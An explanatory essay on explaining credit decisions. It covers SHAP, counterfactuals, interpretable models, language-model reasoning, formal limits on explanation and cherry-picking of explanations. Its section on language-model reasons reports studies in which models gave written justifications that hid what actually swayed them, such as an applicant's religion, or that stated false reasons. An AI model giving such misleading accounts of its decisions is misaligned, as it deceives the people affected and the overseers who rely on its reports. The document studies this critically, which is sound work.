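The CJEU wants the person to be able "fully to understand" the information she receives. The judges supported this with the wording of the GDPR, earlier judgments and the data protection authorities' guidelines, which recommend simple language and "real, tangible examples". They cited no evidence that people understand explanations of this kind, or that a counterfactual explanation is easier to follow than a formula. The best-known judicial suggestion for explaining a credit score therefore rests on the judges' own sense of what an ordinary person would find clear. The court can hardly be faulted for this, since its task in such proceedings is to interpret the law, which national courts then apply to the facts.

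The national court was better placed to gather evidence, and it appointed an expert in CK's case. But the expert's task was to determine which information D&B had to disclose, and most customers would not understand the resulting list. Nobody appears to have asked how a customer with no mathematical training would read it.

Elsewhere the tests concerned the content of the explanation. The Austrian authority wanted the individual's case addressed, the Dutch judges wanted criteria that drivers could use, and the American bureau wanted reasons that matched the model. A judge or an official can apply all of these tests by comparing the letter with the file. This works well for catching missing explanations, evasive ones and explanations given as algebra. It works poorly for detecting that most readers have misunderstood a tidy, specific letter, because the person checking it is a lawyer who already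 knows what happened.

According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority surveyed the public and found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could insist on a human stepping in when a computer decides their case. It reported this shortly before publishing its draft on explanations. This finding concerns awareness of a right, so a different study would be needed to find out whether these people would understand an explanation if they received one.

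## How explanation methods produce their answers

A court can order a credit agency to explain a score, and the agency will usually use software to produce the explanation. An *explanation method* is a procedure for producing an account of why a model gave a particular output. Some methods assign each input feature a share of the score, and others search for a change in the data that would have led to a different decision. A bank can also choose a model simple enough for people to read, or have a language model give reasons for its own decision.

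These approaches can give very different accounts of the same refusal. In another invented example, Ben applies to a bank that approves scores of 58 or more. The typical applicant scores 70, and Ben scores 40. He differs from the typical applicant in only two features: he earns €1,600 a month instead of €2,400, and he owes €15,000 instead of €9,000. The bank can run its model on all four combinations:

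| Income | Debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 70 | Approved |
| Ben's | Typical | 60 | Approved |
| Typical | Ben's | 65 | Approved |
| Ben's | Ben's | 40 | Refused |

Ben's income alone would lower his score by 10 points and his debts alone would lower it by 5, so he would still have got the loan with only one of these problems. Together they lower it by 30 points, because the model deducts another 15 for the combination.

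### Dividing a score among the features

*Feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP. It is based on a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who contributed to it.

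SHAP starts from a *base value*, the model's average output with no information about the applicant, which is 70 here. It then adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. If Ben's income is added first, it lowers the score by 10 points, to 60, and his debts then lower it by 20, to 40. If his debts are added first, they lower the score by 5 points and his income lowers it by 25. Because there is no reason to prefer either order, SHAP averages the two results. Income gets −17.5 and debts get −12.5, which add up to the 30-point drop from the base value to Ben's score.

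For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group, and s is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. With two features, this fraction is always one half, so Ben's income gets ½ × (60 − 70) + ½ × (40 − 65) = −17.5.

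Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a model's score as a sum of shares, one for each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the actual score. A missing feature must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's share must not fall. These are sensible rules for dividing up a score, but someone refused a loan probably wants to know what would have got it approved.

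Ben is 18 points short of the threshold, and either a typical income or typical debts would be enough to reach it. Correcting either one removes the whole 15-point deduction for the combination, but SHAP splits that deduction evenly between the two features. If Ben reads the shares as points he could win back, he would expect a typical income to take him to 57.5 and typical debts to take him to 52.5, and he would conclude that he has to fix both. This would be a natural mistake, and it is a small example of a wider limit that researchers have since proved.

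The shares also don't show the data they were calculated from. If €6,000 of the debt on Ben's file belonged to somebody else, he couldn't tell from the number −12.5 next to the word "debts". A bank could choose to print the recorded amount beside each share, but this isn't part of the method.

Real models have many more features, and each added feature doubles the number of groups in the formula. With 30 features there are more than a billion groups, so most software estimates the shares from a sample of them. A faster version, Tree SHAP, works for models made of many decision trees. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), researchers increasingly combine such models with SHAP. To treat a feature as unknown, the software usually fills in values from other applicants as if the features were unrelated. It can therefore end up averaging over very unlikely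 applicants, such as someone who earns €1,000 a month and has a €600,000 mortgage.

Estimates of this kind can be unstable. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations* (Ballegeer and Bogaert, 2025) examined credit models that account for how much each wrong decision would cost the lender. These models saved money, but the rankings of features became significantly less stable, both with SHAP and with LIME, an older method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant. The instability was worst in data where one outcome was much rarer than the other, as defaults normally are in consumer lending.

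Simple programming errors are another risk. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that reading LIME's results from the obvious place in its output reversed every explanation. The researchers caught the error and wrote an automatic test for it. A lender that made the same mistake might tell applicants that their high incomes had counted against them.

### Searching for a nearby approval

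*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposes explaining a decision by identifying the smallest change that would have produced a different result, and describes how to search for that change. These explanations do not require anyone to understand the model. Wachter and Mittelstadt had earlier denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The CJEU later suggested counterfactual explanations for credit scores.

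The program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's data to make this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Ben's real data, x′ is the altered version, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered version, and y′ is the target score, 58. The first part is large when f(x′) is far from the target. The second part, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The program raises the weight λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution.

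The method must also compare changes in different features, such as €500 of income and €500 of debt. The three researchers suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature normally varies, and adding up the results. Half of all applicants lie within this distance of the median. This approach also tends to produce changes in only one or two features, which keeps the letter short.

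Suppose the deviation is €400 for income and €2,000 for debts, and that Ben's score rises evenly as either figure moves towards the typical value. He would need €576 more a month, a distance of 1.44, or €5,400 less debt, a distance of 2.7. The bank would choose the shorter distance and write that he would have got the loan with a monthly income of €2,176. This would be true, and much more useful to him than the two Shapley shares. But he would not learn that paying off debt would also have worked, even if he had savings to do it with. If the bank had measured distance against a group of customers whose incomes varied half as much, the income distance would have been 2.88, and the bank would have cited his debts instead.

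Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognised that a single counterfactual can mislead. It may point to a correct entry that the person cannot change when another entry is wrong or easier to change. They recommend offering several counterfactuals. They also expected people to use them to check their data for mistakes, but this works only if the explanation mentions the faulty entry. If Ben's debts are recorded incorrectly and the letter mentions only his income, he will probably check his payslips rather than his debt records.

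The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. The three researchers tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a cruder measure, the search proposed changing a student's race to −0.3, although only 0 and 1 had any meaning. With the weighted measure and race restricted to those two values, one of the results was that a Black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race out does not show that the network ignores it, because other changes may lead to the same prediction.

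Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list properties that an explanation might be expected to have and derive five types of counterfactual from them. Their main distinction is between sufficient and necessary reasons. An income of €2,176 is a sufficient reason, since it would have got Ben the loan. His actual income would be a necessary reason for the refusal only if every other income would have led to approval. It is not, because the bank would also have refused him on €1,500. They prove that no method can always find a necessary reason, because some decisions have none.

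They found that nearly all existing methods produce a fairly weak sufficient reason, which holds only if everything else about the person stays the same. Such a reason is fine for explaining a past decision but riskier as advice. For example, if Ben takes a better-paid job in another city, his time at his address drops to zero, and the bank may refuse him again.

### Models that people can read

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its actual rule. If the table above were the bank's whole model, the bank could print it as four lines: everyone starts with 70 points, loses 10 for a low income, loses 5 for high debts, and loses another 15 if both apply. Ben could see that either correction would be enough, and why. The bank would still need to tell him what income and debts it had recorded, and the four lines would not explain why the extra deduction for the combination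 is 15 points and not 5.

Short decision trees, lists of if-then rules, traditional scorecards and *generalised additive models* all belong to this family. A generalised additive model uses a separate curve to assign points for each feature, then adds up the points. A purely additive model could not include the extra deduction for Ben's combination of features unless its designers added a term for that pair.

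Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining *black boxes*, models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. Her central argument is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, the organisation could use it instead of the model. If the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell which.

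An explanation can correctly predict a model's output using features that the model does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and accused the tool of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that included race could imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS did not use race.

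This objection applies less directly to SHAP, whose shares add up to the applicant's score, at least when the software calculates them exactly. But Ben could still draw the wrong conclusion from perfectly calculated shares.

Rudin also discusses data-entry mistakes, which bear on Ana's problem with the missed payments. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If the people entering them make a mistake in 1% of cases, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one. On data from Broward County in Florida, a machine-learning program found a set of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They use only age, sex and number of previous offences, which a defendant could check in a minute.

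Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, particularly for tables of meaningful features, which is what most loan applications are. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables.

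Even without a strict trade-off, interpretable models can be less accurate in particular cases. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair of cases, one with each outcome, in the right order. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box reached 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the black box ordered about 17 more pairs in every thousand correctly. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a larger gap from a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on credit data, in which models that combine many predictors gained 3 to 5 AUC points. That benchmark is older than some of the best additive models. Still, a lender with millions of customers could reasonably care about even a one- or two-point gap.

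Yet traditional scorecards remain the standard in regulated consumer lending, according to the same 2026 paper. Many lenders therefore seem willing to accept any loss of accuracy, and applicants for ordinary loans may already be assessed by a model simple enough for someone to read to them.

Building a good interpretable model also takes work, as Rudin admits. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, the designers have to know the field, and many organisations employ nobody with the right training. She answers that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This argument is convincing for society as a whole but less so for a bank, which pays the analyst while the applicant suffers much of the harm from a wrong refusal. Rudin therefore proposes a legal rule against using a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model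 exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. None of the laws described earlier contains either rule.

A lender that wants to use an interpretable method has many to choose from. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, as loan decisions have, most methods behaved similarly across different kinds of data. This suggests that a bank can often pick the method its customers would find easiest to follow. The researchers limited decision trees to six levels because deeper ones can grow to hundreds or thousands of branching points. A six-level tree can still have 64 endings, which is a lot to print in a letter, but an applicant would need only the six conditions that led to her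 own.

### Reasons written by a language model

A bank could also give Ben's whole application to a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask for a decision with reasons. The model generates both as text, piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of what came before. No step in this process looks up the calculation behind the decision and translates it into words. (Having a language model reword SHAP values from a separate scoring model is a different use.)

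The result might read, "Your debts are too high for your income." As a sentence, this may be the best explanation Ben has had so far, because it conveys that the problem was the combination of debts and income. But he can't tell whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision, because it would sound just as plausible if the decision had depended on his surname.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically tests for such hidden influences. One language model reads a few applications and lists details that might sway a decision. The program then creates pairs of applications that differ in only one of these details and gives them to the model under test. If the detail shifts the decisions significantly in one direction, the program checks the written reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped. It reports a hidden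 influence if no more than 30% of those responses cite the detail as a reason.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In one loan case, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion, with identical finances, reversed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. In one answer the model called the ratio of debt to income a decisive problem, and in the other it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. Across all the loan applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and only 12.4% of its responses in cases where the decision flipped cited religion.

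An average effect of 3.7 points means that religion made no difference to most applicants. For those it did affect, though, the written reason was misleading. An applicant would check her debts and income, find both correct, and conclude that the bank had treated her properly.

If a model rejected an option for the reason it gave, fixing that problem should change its decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this on small, freely available models. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, mostly about films, each with a short profile. After choosing one, the model had to say what a rejected option lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact to that option's profile and asked again. In one case, a model said it rejected a 1921 film because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence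 about a director's death in 2010 from another option's profile, put the 1921 film's title into it, and added it to that film's profile. The model then switched to the film, even though the sentence was not true of it. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not make the model switch.

The results were mixed. In the main test, on 387 questions, Rastogi looked at the cases where only one of the two insertions made the model switch. The missing fact caused the switch about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the effect did not clearly reappear with three other models, or when the original three had six options to choose from. About 32% of the specific reasons were also plainly false, because the fact the model called missing was in the profile. A loan applicant might prefer an error like that to the religion case, because someone who is refused for not supplying a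 payslip, but did supply one, knows exactly what to complain about.

Language models are also poor at producing counterfactuals for their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers gave seven models cases about income, house prices and heart disease, and asked each model to change a case so that its own prediction would change. They then gave the altered case to a fresh copy of the model. When the models could make any change, the prediction changed as intended in 76% to 100% of cases. When they had to make the smallest possible change, this fell to between 9% and 65%. A model could correctly tell Ben that he would get the loan if he earned €10,000 a month, but that would not help him. If he asked for the smallest raise that would get him the loan, the model might give a figure at which it would still refuse him.

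*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence. In its experiment, other AI models predicted how a language model would decide slightly altered cases, with and without its explanation of the original decision. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So the stated reasons carry information about how a model decides. But an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the one factor that mattered to a particular person, so this result is compatible with the hidden influence of religion. Because the predictions came from AI models, the experiment also doesn't show whether Ben could have made the same use of the explanations.

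Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments with stronger ones, which may do better. But the largest proprietary models in the 2026 predictions experiment showed no clear improvement with size.

### Testing a language model from outside

A bank can change a language model's input and observe how the output changes, as with any other model, so it does not have to rely on the reasons the model writes. This is harder with a language model because it produces free text instead of a score and can give different answers to the same question.

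Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) deal with both problems in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They run the same input many times and use a second program to score each output for a chosen property, such as negative sentiment. They combine these scores into one number, such as their average. Then they hide one word or sentence of the input at a time and repeat the runs. If the number falls below a chosen threshold, the hidden part is an explanation. If no single part is enough, they try combinations, starting with the smallest.

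Their simplest example is a request for a "horrible" short story about a dog, which they ran 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model. Most of the stories were negative, but not all. Without the word "horrible", the average tone became positive, though the model still wrote some gloomy stories. The explanation is therefore a statement about probabilities. In a case like Ben's, the model might refuse his application in eight runs out of ten, but in only three if the bank hides the sentence about his debts. Ben might then fairly ask why a single run decided his loan.

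Goethals and colleagues tested the method on political slant, toxic language and sentiment, not on loans. Applying it to credit would be laborious but possible. For a 40-sentence application, with ten runs per version, the bank would need 410 runs before hiding any sentences in combination. Hiding a sentence also differs from correcting it, because an application that doesn't mention debts is unusual, and the omission itself may affect the model's output.

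Rudin would presumably tell the bank to use a scorecard. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, replies that an organisation cannot replace a language model with a decision tree when the work is reading letters, reports and other free text. But he agrees with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for contesting a decision, because a person who disputes such an explanation is disputing an approximation of the model. This seems right for somebody who wants to challenge the model's reasoning, but it matters less to Ana, who only has to show that two missed payments are not hers.

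Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of factors linked by explicit probabilities. For a benefit claim, a language model would extract facts such as income, residence and employment status from the documents. The network would then calculate the result from those facts, and a language model would put it into words. Experts would design the network beforehand, so a claimant could challenge a particular fact or link in it. Leonelli considers converting free text into the network's categories an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network will use the wrong income, but the claimant could still see that income in the record and correct it.

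## Mathematical limits on what an explanation can tell a person

People given an explanation usually draw conclusions from it about other cases. If the bank writes to Ben that it would have given him the loan on an income of €2,176 a month, he will probably assume that €2,300 would have been enough too. In this invented example he would be right, because his score rises evenly with his income. But the letter does not guarantee this, and researchers have proved that for some kinds of model even a correct explanation does not justify any such conclusion.

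### A minimum standard

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask when an explanation adds anything to what a person already knows from the decision itself. They study local post-hoc explanations, such as SHAP values and counterfactuals, which concern one person's result. They have replaced the main definition in the paper's 2025 version with a simpler one.

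Their definition depends on what the recipient knows. Ben does not know the bank's model, f, but he may know what kind of model it is. Let F be the set of all models he considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most six levels. Once he knows his own score, he can discard every model that would have given him a different one. Once he has the explanation, he can also discard every model for which that explanation would be false. If x₀ is Ben's data, he is left with these sets, first P and then Q:

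P = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

Q = {g in P : the explanation Ben received is also correct for g at x₀}

Now draw a random sample S of other people. Each model gives these people a list of scores. Write P[S] for all the lists that models in P can produce, and Q[S] for all the lists that models in Q can produce. The explanation is *informative* if, for large enough samples,

Pr(Q[S] ⊊ P[S]) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that Q[S] lies inside P[S] and is smaller. The condition requires some chance that the explanation rules out at least one way the model might have scored the other people. If there is no such chance at any sample size, Ben knows no more about how the bank treats anyone else than he did with only his score.

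This standard is weak because an explanation can meet it by restricting the model's behaviour only for applicants almost identical to Ben. Günther and colleagues call the standard necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

An explanation can be faithful without being informative. Suppose the bank explains Ben's score of 40 by saying that the model gave him 40. This is perfectly faithful, but every model in P gives him 40, so he can't rule out any of them. An account unrelated to the model, such as the largest number on his application form, also fails. The standard therefore requires more than faithfulness. The CJEU also required more when it said an explanation must be useful, though it did not define usefulness as precisely.

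### Which explanations meet the standard

The results cover four kinds of explanation for data in tables: SHAP, counterfactuals, *gradients* and *anchors*. Gradients measure how fast the score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below €1,800 and debts above €10,000", together with the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

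| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A smooth function whose gradient is limited in size and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | A tree with a limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree with a limited depth |
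| Anchor without exceptions | None of the types studied | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with a limited depth |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest | None of the types studied | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for ordinary counterfactuals is short. Suppose the bank gives Ben one altered application that the model would approve, and he knows only that the model is a decision tree, possibly a very deep one. Take any tree g that gives Ben his actual score, and any finite list of other applicants. We can add branches to g that approve every application in a tiny box around the altered one. The box can be small enough to exclude Ben and everyone on the list, provided nobody on the list matches the altered application exactly. (If the features are continuous, the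 chance of an exact match is zero.) The new tree approves the altered application, as the bank said, and gives Ben and everyone on the list the same scores as g did. Ben therefore cannot rule out the scores g gave those people, whatever they were.

A limit on depth blocks this construction. If g is a six-level tree and needs all 64 of its endings to give Ben and 63 other people their scores, it has none left for the box, so the letter does rule something out.

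A similar argument applies to SHAP. Ben's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its output for data that share at least one exact feature value with his. A deep enough tree can keep all of this fixed and still score any finite list of other people in any way. This remains true even when the model adds up a separate contribution for each feature, the case that suits SHAP best. Ben could learn exactly how much his income of €1,600 lowered his score and still not know how an income of €1,601 would affect it.

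Günther and colleagues prove that these explanations stay uninformative for any finite number of people. A consumer group could collect a million letters and still be unable to rule out any pattern of decisions for everybody else. The results also hold when the bank has the best intentions and calculates everything exactly. Plainer wording would not help either, because the explanations do not contain the missing information.

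Every real model has a finite size, and many lenders use scorecards simple enough for explanations to be informative, but a loan applicant can rely on that simplicity only if somebody tells her about it. The standard also concerns certainty. Ben cannot rule out a bizarre model with certainty, but he might reasonably consider one unlikely, and the researchers leave a probabilistic version of the standard to future work. An explanation of a tree with 30 levels counts as informative because the tree's depth is limited, but such a tree can have more than a billion endings, so the explanation may be of no practical use.

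These results concern what a person can infer about the model, so they hardly affect Ana, who only needs to see the incorrect entries in her file.

### Why banks rarely know the closest counterfactual

A counterfactual is more informative if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because it then covers a whole region. If Ben knows that no smaller change would have led to approval, he knows that the model refuses everyone whose data are closer to his than the counterfactual is. Ordinary search programs don't provide this guarantee. A bank could make the search easier by changing only one feature at a time, but Günther and colleagues show that the result is again uninformative for complex models, because the search checks only a few straight lines through the data.

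Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey how hard it is to find the closest counterfactual. A computer can do it quickly for a single decision tree or a simple weighted sum of features. For common neural networks and combinations of many trees, the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method that always worked would also solve a huge family of other problems that computer scientists generally believe have no fast solution. Assuming that belief is correct, they also prove that no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best value of the formula in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for neural networks with one hidden layer or for sums of decision trees.

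These are worst-case results, mostly for yes-or-no features, leaving continuous features such as income largely unexplored. Artelt and colleagues also note that approximate searches often produce useful counterfactuals. A bank can therefore usually find some change that would have led to approval, but with a complex model it will struggle to guarantee that no smaller change would have been enough.

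### Saving up to 14,000 dollars

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how the problem in the proof with the tiny box could affect a careful loan applicant. She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She works out that if she can increase her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

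Her plan assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that if $14,000 is enough, any larger amount is too, and that a higher income won't hurt her application. In symbols, if x is the altered application, t is the pass mark and e is a one-unit increase in a feature such as her balance, then f(x + λe) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0. She also assumes *stability*, meaning that she would still be approved after modest changes in other features, including her being two years older. Formally, there is a box around x, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which every application scores at least t. She may even assume that the bank would give the same advice to people like her.

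A complex model can break both assumptions. Suppose the bank's model makes the following decisions (the last two rows are invented):

| Age | Income | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refused |
| 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approved |
| 32 | $50,000 | $15,000 | Refused |
| 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Refused |

The bank's explanation is correct, as the second row shows. Yet the model would refuse her if she saved an extra $1,000, and also if she followed her plan exactly. She could not tell from the letter whether the bank used this model or a sensible one.

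A *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees, can end up with small pockets of approval and refusal that nobody intended. Günther and colleagues trained one with 20 trees on Californian census data to predict who had a high income. In the case they plotted, the counterfactual failed if the person worked more hours than it required, and it wasn't stable either. A single decision tree with ten levels, trained on the same data, behaved much as a reader would expect.

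They prove that a stable counterfactual is informative and that a merely monotone one may not be. A promise about larger balances that holds every other feature fixed covers only a single line through the data, and a random sample has no chance of including anybody on that line. The mathematical standard seems stricter than some applicants need. A promise that any balance above $14,000 will do is enough for the woman if an aunt gives her $12,000 next week, but she needs stability for a plan that takes two years.

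### Many correct explanations for one refusal

Even if the model behaves sensibly, the bank can usually choose among several correct explanations. In Ben's case, changing the measure of distance switched the advice from his income to his debts. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran several counterfactual programs on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching programs, a lender could bring any feature into the explanation. It could also adjust a program's settings, or rerun a program that has a random element until it produced a convenient answer.

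Feature attributions also vary by method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The paper defends the methods because many of them measure different quantities and can hardly be expected to agree. That is fair, but it does little to help an applicant who receives one ranking and doesn't know what it measures. A lender could at least use the method proposed in *GRANITE* (2026) to look for groups of cases in which different methods agree.

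SHAP can also give different explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it twice to explain one refusal by a model, using German credit data. In one run the top three features were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the other they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. The model's prediction was the same both times, with high confidence. The rankings changed because SHAP fills in unknown features from a sample of other people. The researchers used samples of 100, as the software's official tutorials often do. Summarising the other applicants in clusters made the runs more consistent, but the results could then differ sharply from those based on all the data. If an American lender took its principal reasons for the refusal from these two runs, the two resulting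 notices would have no reason in common.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, group counterfactuals with the American statements of reasons because both pick out a few features and leave the rest of the model hidden. They warn that this selection gives decision makers unchecked power. The choice of features matters because an applicant may want an explanation for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that one counterfactual cannot serve both an applicant who wants to get the next loan and one who wants to challenge the last refusal. To challenge a refusal, an applicant needs to know whether changing something the bank should not have considered, such as her sex, would have altered the result. The number of counterfactuals needed to settle this grows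 exponentially with the number of suspect features. Ten features can be combined in 1,023 ways, far too many for a letter, though a regulator's computer could work through them.

### Catching a cherry-picked explanation

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when choosing an explanation becomes cheating. An organisation that provides explanations has a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a rule for ranking the candidates they produce, such as preferring the fewest changes. The organisation must settle this rule before it sees the candidates. A counterfactual e for a person x is *cherry-picked* if it does not rank first under the rule (rankₓ(e) > 1).

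In one example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It could explain that it would have approved a man earning €28,000, or that it would have approved her with an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. The bank prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so it should send the first, which changes two details, including gender, rather than three. Sending the second to avoid awkward questions would be cherry-picking.

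But the bank can easily avoid giving the explanation that mentions gender. It can tell an auditor that it ranks candidate explanations by their overall distance from the applicant's data. With each numerical feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the explanation that mentions gender has a distance of 1.044 and the harmless one has a distance of 1.025, so the harmless one now comes first. Many researchers would consider this ranking rule reasonable. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure *omittance*.

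They tested how often an auditor would notice that an imaginary provider was avoiding explanations that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. The test used census data, a random forest and DiCE, a popular counterfactual program. The auditor had the provider's code and its stated ranking rule. When the rule was to rank explanations by distance, ten cases were enough to expose the provider. When the rule was to rank them by fewest changes, so many candidate explanations tied that none of the first ten cases exposed the provider, and only eight of the first 100 did.

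In a further test, the researchers stopped DiCE from changing the sensitive features and compared the results with unrestricted runs. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first solution it finds, so a narrower search sometimes finds one with fewer changes. In those 25 comparisons, an auditor who favored explanations with fewer changes would have preferred the ones that could not mention sensitive features.

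Hinns and colleagues also prove that detection is impossible if the auditor knows nothing about the models, methods and ranking rule. Any given explanation could have come from some model and some method, and the auditor can never rule out that a better one existed. The proof is almost trivial, but customers who have only their letters to compare are in this position. Detection is sometimes possible if the bank has committed to a simple type of model. For example, a scorecard that just adds up points cannot approve only low-earning men and high-earning women. If the bank's letters imply that pattern, its account of the model must be wrong.

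The researchers therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the random numbers the software uses, and agreeing on common standards within a sector such as banking. An auditor who reproduces an explanation can confirm that the stated procedure produces it, but not that the bank tried nothing else. More basically, the definition needs a ranking rule, and none of the laws described earlier makes lenders announce one. A lender without a rule can send whichever correct explanation it prefers, although hiding discrimination this way would not make the discrimination legal.

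### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues, who worked out the example with $14,000, also propose a remedy. The provider would attach an *explanation card* to each explanation, stating where the explanation holds and which conclusions the reader should not draw. They wrote a sample card for a loan applicant, using old German data with amounts in marks. The bank refuses the loan because the applicant has no savings, and suggests saving 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same refusal and the same advice.

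With such a card, the woman saving toward $14,000 would know whether $15,000 would also be accepted and up to what age the offer held. If the approval held only between $13,900 and $14,100, she could see that and give up on the plan. A card might also give applicants grounds to contest a decision. The German applicant, for example, could reasonably ask why opening a checking account should put the loan at risk.

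To write a card for a counterfactual, the bank needs a guaranteed region of stability. If the model is a single decision tree, the bank can read this region off the branches. Each fork on the way to an approval sets an upper or lower limit for one feature, and together these limits define a region where the tree approves everybody. The sample card comes from such a tree. A random forest or a neural network has no single path to read, so the bank would have to establish the region another way. Checking a few hundred nearby cases would not guarantee it. The cards are therefore easiest to produce for models that a person could read anyway, though a card is shorter than a whole tree.

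The guarantee also applies only to the current model. If the bank retrains its model before the woman turns 34, what her card says may no longer hold. Artelt and colleagues report that, for common neural networks, finding counterfactuals that remain valid under plausible changes to the model is also NP-hard.

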